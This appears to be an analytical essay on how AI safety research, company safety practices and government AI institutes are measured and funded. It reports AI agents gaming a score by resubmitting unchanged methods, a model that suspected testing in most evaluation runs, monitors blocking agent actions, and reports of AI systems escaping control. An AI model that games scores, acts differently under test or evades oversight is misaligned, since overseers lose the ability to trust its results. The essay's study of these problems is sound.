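The rise from 2% to 3% may reflect changes to the database rather than a real increase. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements in how the database identifies authors' institutions and research fields. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in the first edition to 21% in the latest, even though the two periods overlap by four years. A change in the data is a more likely cause of that drop than a collapse in American research.

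A newer dataset covers only papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers from 2019 onwards to identify those about the safety of advanced AI.

| Papers counted | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, English-language AI articles | 2017–2022 | 2% |
| ETO, English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | 2% |
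| ETO, English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | about 3% |
| Three conferences | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Three conferences | 2025 | 6.1% |
| Two conferences (NeurIPS not yet held) | 2026 | 8.3% |

The newest share, 8.3%, is about 25 times the 0.3% of 2019. Some of the increase may reflect changes in how authors describe their work rather than in the work itself, because the classifier reads only titles and abstracts. But accepted safety papers rose from 9 to 999 a year, and changes in wording are unlikely to explain most of that growth.

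The growth has come largely from outside the organisations in lists like McAleese's. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, counting only papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of such links, which hardly changes the result. So the academic who complained about undercounting was probably right, and the number of people at safety organisations is a poor guide to the number doing safety research.

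The share of a company's AI papers that concern safety tends to overstate how much of its research does, because developers rarely publish work that would help competitors improve their models but lose less by publishing safety research. About 7% of Microsoft's AI articles in ETO's data concern safety, more than twice the overall share, but this is weak evidence of how its researchers spend their time.

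### How the definition changes the share

ETO's definition covers any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects. It includes work on bias, explainability and resistance to corrupted data in any kind of AI system. Because the definition is so broad, Robert Bosch, a maker of car parts, has 93 safety articles in ETO's data, compared with Meta's 124. ETO does not count research agendas or most work on privacy, and it is less likely to count policy papers.

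The conference dataset is narrower and puts fairness and general reliability in separate classes, but what it counts as safety is still debatable. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 are on training models to behave as intended, which also makes them more useful. Counting only five topics closely tied to losing control of AI (overseeing systems that are hard to check, testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, deception, and control) leaves 315 papers and lowers the safety share for all years from 4.2% to 0.6%.

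Neither figure is wrong. The broad definition is better for someone worried about unreliable AI in hospitals, and the narrow one for someone worried about models deceiving their developers. But ETO's 3% is not the share of research devoted to preventing catastrophe, because much of the research it includes had other aims.

### Whether money and attention move together

If papers followed money closely, one count could stand in for the other. A dataset released in July 2026 tests this by setting grants beside preprints for each branch of safety research. It records 323 events in the field's history since 2005, including 79 grants worth $764 million. For each branch, its compiler worked out how many papers the grants would have produced at the field's average rate:

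expected papers = grants to the branch × average papers per dollar

Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its $1 million in recorded grants. Governance had fewer papers than expected, although its grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, had no recorded grants before 2024 and then $96.7 million in two years, mostly from new government institutes. The compiler concluded that funding and research almost never arrive together.

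The evidence for that is thin. The dataset has about $335 million of grants for 2024 to mid-2026, well under the $566 million that Manifund's listed funders gave in 2025 alone, so it misses much of the money. The comparison also depends on how grants are labelled. The largest category, $326 million, is for building up the field through fellowships and similar programs, and some of those fellows work on interpretability. Companies also pay for a lot of interpretability research themselves. The dataset keeps venture capital separate, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Adding that investment to the grants would eliminate the 37-fold gap.

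Grants come in bursts, often prompted by a political decision, while papers build up over years, so a single year's count of either can mislead about the other.

### When AI agents do the research

Using headcounts and paper counts to measure safety research assumes that research takes people's time, which is becoming less true. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and built on one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

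For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

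Work done by AI agents adds nothing to a headcount and almost nothing to a budget. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though neither sum includes the chips for training the models. Those 240 agent-hours equal six weeks of full-time work.

Paper counts have the opposite problem. The agents wrote a short paper for every method before testing it. With about 150 methods per fault, the experiment produced roughly 1,500 papers, more than the 999 safety papers that the two conferences accepted in 2026. Nobody submitted these to a conference, but similar papers could easily inflate a count that relies on preprints.

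Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can score, but much of safety research has no such tests, so their result does not show that the field as a whole is now nearly free. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks without clear right answers, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. More agent-hours would not help and might increase their false confidence.

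If that argument is right, the main shortage is of people who can tell good safety research from bad. Even for faults that tests can score, Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. In 2026, hiring managers were already reporting a shortage of experienced researchers, even as fellowships produced thousands of junior ones. A headcount counts junior and experienced researchers equally, so it could double while the field's capacity to check its own work barely grew.

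## What AI companies disclose and how outsiders rate them

Figures for safety spending and staff are least reliable for the AI companies, where outsiders have had to estimate them from team pages and rules of thumb. In 2026 one developer disclosed its finances to investors. Several organisations grade the developers, mostly on what the companies publish.

### What Anthropic's accounts contain

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a 338-page prospectus to sell shares on the stock market. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and that compute and infrastructure cost 48% of that, or about $7.8 billion. Anthropic does not report how much of this sum went to safety. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes Anthropic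 describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and saying that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

The filing does separate out paying customers, who accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 38% in 2025. The other 73% or more covers free users, Anthropic's own use of its models, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. That figure would be the same whether the company spent 1% of its compute on safety or 30%. Some safety spending may also fall within the customers' 27%, since the filters that screen their requests need compute.

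The only figure for the safety share comes from a separate disclosure in September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic sorted one week's computing work, from 13 to 20 July, using what Gan calls best-effort labels, and estimated that about 6% of research compute went to safety. Combining this with the accounts gives a rough ceiling:

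safety compute ≤ $7.8 billion × 73% × 6% ≈ $340 million in six months

The true figure is lower because not all of the 73% was research. The estimate also assumes that one week in July was typical of the preceding half-year. Even half the ceiling, which excludes salaries, would be $340 million a year, or 60% of what all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), Anthropic warned against reading the 6% as a measure of effort, since much safety research needs few chips (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). But Anthropic classified the projects itself, and outsiders cannot tell how it classified those that made a model both safer and more useful.

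The same disclosure includes some figures on what Anthropic's safety systems do, which are rarer than figures on cost. In August 2026, monitoring software blocked about one in every 47,000 decisions by the company's AI agents, or more than 20,000 out of over a billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those reached a human reviewer. These figures show the scale of the monitoring but not how well it works, because a low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely misbehave or that the software rarely detects it when they do.

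Some costs of safety never appear as an expense because they are revenue the company did not earn. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was still playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has to use its prospectus to reassure investors as well as warn them, so the document is weak evidence of how much the company would give up.

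Outsiders can only roughly estimate how developers divide their compute, and two sets of estimates from Epoch AI have no category for safety. The first splits spending at three companies into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, though Epoch AI cannot separate out Anthropic's staff costs. The second, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), covers the compute that five large developers use for research and for running models.

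Even when a company gives outside evaluators access, readers may not be able to check their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and had unusually deep access to the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

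### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people do what people intend. No other large developer has made as specific a promise about safety resources.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it acquired later. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and its stock then doubled every year. By July 2027 it would have 1,600 units, and the promised 20 units would be 1.25% of the total. The wording also left unclear whether OpenAI would run 20 units continuously for four years or spread 20 units' worth of computing across the whole period, which is a much smaller amount.

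OpenAI gave the work to a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. That same month, unnamed people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never received close to 20%.

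This is good evidence that the team did not get what its leaders expected, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI could count alignment work in its other teams, and the four years do not end until July 2027. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping the promise, because it has not published how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much of that compute alignment researchers have used since, or which projects would count.

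A company could make a similar pledge today that would be easier to check. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Cloud providers can already see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But Gan points out that it is harder to see what research is for than to see that chips are being used for it. An auditor would therefore still need a definition of safety research and someone inside the company to apply it honestly.

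### The AI Safety Index

Outside raters try to make up for the missing accounts by judging a company's conduct as a whole. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies.

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on each company from research papers, policy documents and news reports, and sends the companies a questionnaire. The previous edition's questionnaire had 34 questions, most of them multiple-choice (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute organises the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven unpaid experts use it to give letter grades with short justifications. The institute then converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

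| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F | D |
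| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not rated | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, is the industry's weakest area. The panel credited some constructive attempts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but called the efforts "entirely inadequate". One objection was that "detection is not prevention", because a company may learn to detect a deceptive model and still have no way to make the next one honest.

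Small changes in the letter grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Changes in the ranking are more informative. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while the same three companies stayed at the top.

Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable because the list of companies has changed. The first edition, in 2024, graded six companies. Anthropic got a C and the other five a D+ or lower, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The winter 2025 edition covered eight companies, and five answered the questionnaire for the first time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). A company that starts answering questions may get a better grade without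 changing anything else. Graders may also expect more of a company as its models grow more capable, which would lower its grade if its practices stayed the same.

The Index rewards openness heavily, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. That is sensible if outsiders need information to hold companies to account, but it means that a company doing careful work in silence will score badly. The range of conduct is also wide. The panel criticised several companies for seeking military contracts after earlier bans on such work, which many people would regard as a serious matter but which has little to do with safety research as defined here. (Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties.)

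The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and the panel includes Russell, who thinks the industry's whole approach is unsafe. This does not make the grades wrong, but a panel with different views of the danger could give every company a higher mark on the same evidence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers of AI systems that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

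### The Seoul commitments and a stricter test

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), marks each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures kill people, whereas the Index asks experts for an overall judgement. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or say what capabilities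 would make them pause.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had produced the document they promised, but even the best did poorly when judged on whether it contained what they had said it would. SaferAI's criteria are demanding, and some come from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers can calculate probabilities from decades of failure data. AI developers have no comparable data, which partly excuses the missing numbers but is a weaker excuse for not naming a point at which they would stop.

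Anthropic publishes its own account of how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments in its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. In a related document, it lists practices next to the commitments they support. For example, it lists an accredited certificate for its AI management system under the Seoul commitments. Such a certificate confirms that a company has procedures, but not that its limits on risk are strict enough.

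Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than most rivals in both SaferAI's ratings and the Index, and no company comes close to full marks in either. The two sets of ratings are not fully independent, because both rely largely on documents that the companies wrote. Both methods detect a missing policy much more easily than one that staff ignore, and they provide little information about models that a company uses only internally.

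Companies' changing promises are also a problem for both. The Index's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger thresholds, and accused them of "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system weakening before governments had built a durable replacement.

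Anthropic has defended the change. Its earlier policy required it to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. This argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful one takes the lead. But a pledge to pause that lapses whenever rivals are moving fast will not apply in the conditions for which people wanted it.

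Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that good practices spread because rivals copy whatever attracts recruits and customers to a more responsible company. The evidence in the Index is mixed. Meta improved and some practices have become common, but four leading companies retreated on the same promise, which suggests that bad practices spread too.

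### Anthropic's training delay

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. A commenter on that post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which may matter more than the delay.

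The move went further than some readers had expected from the prospectus. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI may advance, thought Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect could be this small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods.

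Lifland expected a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it would apply to every new model and so slow the use of each model to build the next.

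Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks may be a real sacrifice for a company with a short lead and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's figures also come from a model with wide uncertainty, and his group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. One of the main reasons for waiting was to make the weights harder to steal, but neither estimate covers whether they will be in January. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee, and they may be able to find out.

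## Budgets, staff and powers of government AI bodies

Outside evaluators can examine an AI company only as far as the company lets them, unless they have a legal right to insist. Among the three best-known Western government AI bodies, only the EU AI Office has that right. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models by agreement with the developers and cannot issue fines.

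| | US: CAISSI | UK: AISI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | £66 million (2025/26), then £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | No separate figure; part of the Commission |
| Staff | About 25, if all the money went on staff (estimate) | About 50 technical researchers (outside estimate, September 2025) | Over 140, including 71 in the two enforcement units (mid-2026) |
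| Can demand information? | No | No | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine on a model developer | None | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House (November 2026) | Science and technology ministry | A Commission directorate |

The estimate of CAISSI's staff uses McAleese's figure of $400,000 a year per safety researcher.

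### Money

In January 2026 the US Congress passed its science spending for the fiscal year ending that September. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the accompanying statement directs at least $55 million to AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, of which up to $10 million is for the centre. The full $10 million would be about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion appropriation.

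The US government as a whole spends more than this on testing models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre is to lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Those bodies pay for their own work, and outsiders cannot see how much of it concerns advanced AI.

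AISI has several times as much. DSIT (2025), the UK ministry that AISI belongs to, planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Before inflation, that is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. The ministry described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", but warned that it might move funds between years, so actual spending may differ.

A year later the government changed course. In October 2026 it announced an AI package (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The package included an additional £120 million ($161 million) for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) gives the same sum. Hürriyet does not say how many years the money covers. It would raise AISI's budget to £100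 million a year if spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, or triple the budget for one year if spent all at once.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) puts "another £500 million" towards testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If AISI's £120 million is the testing part, quoting the full £500 million as spending on AI testing overstates that spending about fourfold.

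ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That fraction matches AISI's old planned budget of £60 million, or about $80 million at Hürriyet's exchange rate. If the extra money covers three years, the fraction will fall to about one-thirteenth.

CAISSI and AISI have tiny budgets compared with the companies. Anthropic spent about $7.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or $43 million a day. CAISSI's annual budget would cover less than six hours of that spending, and AISI's £60 million would cover about two days. Testers don't need to spend as much as developers, but repeatedly testing an AI agent that works for hours at a time also takes a lot of computing power.

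### Counting staff in Brussels and elsewhere

The AI Office's staff figures for 2026 look inconsistent because they describe different parts of the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a figure of 71 for the safety unit and a second unit, for regulation and compliance, combined.

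About 30 people work on compliance and just over 40 on the dangers of the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The other 70 or so work elsewhere in the office, which also promotes AI research and the use of AI in Europe. The office's total staff of 140 is therefore roughly double the number of people supervising AI companies.

The Commission expects about 40 more contract posts in the two enforcement units during 2027. The total will reach about 111 if all of them are new and nobody leaves, but some may replace people whose contracts end.

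Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The shortfall is 89 people now and would still be 49 after the planned hiring. A staff of 160 would provide about 18 people for each of the nine large developers that the Future of Life Institute grades. That does not seem excessive for a body that has to read safety documents, test models, investigate incidents and defend its decisions in court. But the right number depends on how many models the office examines itself and how many it checks only by reviewing documents, so another analyst could justify 100 or 300.

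The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. McAleese's estimate of 50 technical researchers there is probably too low. With £66 million in funding, that would be about £1.3 million per researcher, so either AISI has more researchers or it spends most of the money on other things. Some of the money does go to other things, including compute, policy staff and more than £15 million in grant funding for outside research.

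### Legal powers

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give access. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the EU market.

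Developers who break the rules or refuse to cooperate face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $32.6 billion, twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, the limit would be about $980 million, nearly 100 times CAISSI's annual budget. (The higher fines that Politis reports, up to 7% of turnover, are for banned uses of AI.)

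A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office's supervision, and the office accepts complaints from the public, whistleblowers at AI companies and firms that build products on other companies' models. This outside help may partly make up for its small staff. But the powers are only four months old, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules.

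AISI has no such powers, although its directors have given the government a strong warning. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, describes how companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

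AISI's main tool, testing, is also becoming less reliable. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of runs. Because a model may behave differently in a test, testers also need other evidence, such as records from training or from the company's internal use of the model. Companies have more reason to withhold these records.

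Burnham responded to the letter by asking AI companies to be transparent, offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation and proposing an international agreement. The announcement from the Prime Minister's Office imposes no duty on AI developers. It promotes a bill that would make providers of essential services, data centres and managed IT, who are likely victims of cyberattacks, report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the UK Parliament published a letter asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements existed.

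The American centre, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list omits loss of control, which the EU's safety unit covers explicitly. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor them. No dedicated law sets out CAISI's duties, though a bill in Congress would create one.

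Voluntary testing has advantages. Companies may show a research partner unfinished models and embarrassing results that they would hide from an inspector, and an institute without enforcement duties can assign all its staff to research. AISI has been able to test leading models before release, which suggests that the arrangement works while companies see a benefit in it, but it offers the least protection against developers that have something to hide.

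China's system relies more on compulsion and is less transparent. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of AI chatbot to the public. This is a stronger barrier to release than any in the US or the UK, but much of the assessment concerns banned political content rather than the dangers discussed here. China's nearest equivalent to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing research bodies. Its launch in 2025 gave foreign institutes a partner but did not create a large new agency, and there is no budget comparable with those in the table.

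Smaller countries cannot test every important model themselves. Australia's government set aside A$29.9 million to establish an AI Safety Institute, about a quarter of AISI's planned budget for one year. In May 2026 the two institutes agreed to work together on tracking advanced AI, including its use in cyberattacks, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Sharing results makes sense when both countries use the same models, but when Australia relies on AISI's results, it is also limited by AISI's lack of power over the developers.

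### Independence

CAISSI has had three names in under three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It took its current name after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Leadership turnover has probably harmed the centre more than name changes have. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of starting. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason for the resignation. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

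In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

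The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The latest assessment listed on NIST's page for the centre is of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The centre may still be testing American companies' models, but the public cannot see the results.

Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The evidence of interference is limited, since it comes from anonymous former officials and the Associated Press did not report any changed findings. But outsiders would need published findings to detect interference, so the lack of publication is a serious loss whatever the reason. The centre's mandate also gives it some stake in the outcome, because besides testing models it is supposed to protect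 American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation.

AISI is also part of a ministry, and it published its November letter at the prime minister's request. Still, its record is better. In 2026 it disclosed that its own agents had acted against real people, and it published test results that were unwelcome to both companies and ministers. Its greater weakness is that it depends on the companies it tests. It needs their permission to see unreleased models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of its Alignment Project. There is no sign that this has softened its findings, but a company unhappy with a report could stop cooperating.

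Independence from politicians can also make a body less accountable. In September 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament complained that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away. The delay may have been just poor administration, but Parliament's questions are one of the few outside checks on an institution with no statute defining its duties.

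The European Commission has a different conflict of interest, because it both polices AI companies and wants Europe to have a larger AI industry. Its leaders also have to deal with foreign governments that object to fines on their companies. The scientific panel provides some protection because its members are independent experts, but they advise the Commission, which makes the decisions. However, the AI Office has the legal power to demand evidence, so it depends less on developers' goodwill than either of the other bodies.

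### Comparisons with older regulators

The US nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is much larger. It asked for 2,900 staff and about $995 million for fiscal 2025, roughly 100 times CAISI's budget and 12 times AISI's planned £60 million. But the NRC oversees 94 power reactors belonging to about 30 companies, while only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. The difference per company is smaller, based on the nine AI developers graded in July 2026.

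| Body | Firms | Money per firm | Staff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, fiscal 2025 request | About 30 | $33 million | 97 |
| AISI, 2026/27 plan | 9 | $9 million | 6 researchers (estimate) |
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | 9 | $1 million | 3 (estimate) |
| EU enforcement units, mid-2026 | 9 | No separate budget | 8 |

The NRC has 12 times as much money as AISI in total, but less than four times as much per firm. If AISI concentrated on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it would have about $27 million for each, not far below the NRC's figure per firm. CAISSI is still far behind by all of these measures.

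Even the per-firm figures compare agencies that do different work. The NRC licenses reactors and stations inspectors at power plants, but it also regulates nuclear fuel, waste and radioactive materials in hospitals, so $33 million overstates what it spends on each power company. AISI does research and has no licensing role. The mismatch is larger for aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has about 45,000 employees, but most of them run the air traffic control system, which has no equivalent in AI.

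A better comparison is the number of staff who supervise each company. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 staff, while some 1,500 Boeing employees did checks on the FAA's behalf. The office had more than five times the EU's staff per AI developer, but it did not stop Boeing from underestimating the danger of a flight-control system. Even a regulator that is large by AI standards can therefore rely too heavily on what a company tells it.

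The US Food and Drug Administration has a budget of about $7 billion, nearly half of it from fees that companies pay. Its income can therefore grow as companies submit more products, whereas CAISI's and AISI's budgets depend on what politicians give them. However, an agency funded by fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

The size of an older regulator also doesn't measure how much supervision a technology needs. Governments built up nuclear, aviation and medicines regulation over decades, often after disasters, and some of the resulting work may cost more than it is worth. AI could need less supervision because it has fewer developers and no factories containing dangerous material to inspect. It could also need more, because developers replace their best models within months and each new model may have untested abilities, whereas a reactor's design changes little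 over its lifetime.

### Pay and hiring

More money would not automatically give these bodies the people they need. Pay for most US federal employees on the general pay scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year. Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or about $300,000 for a year of full-time work, and leading companies can offer more, plus shares. If Congress multiplied CAISSI's budget by ten but kept the pay cap, the centre could hire more people, but not necessarily those who understand the newest models best.

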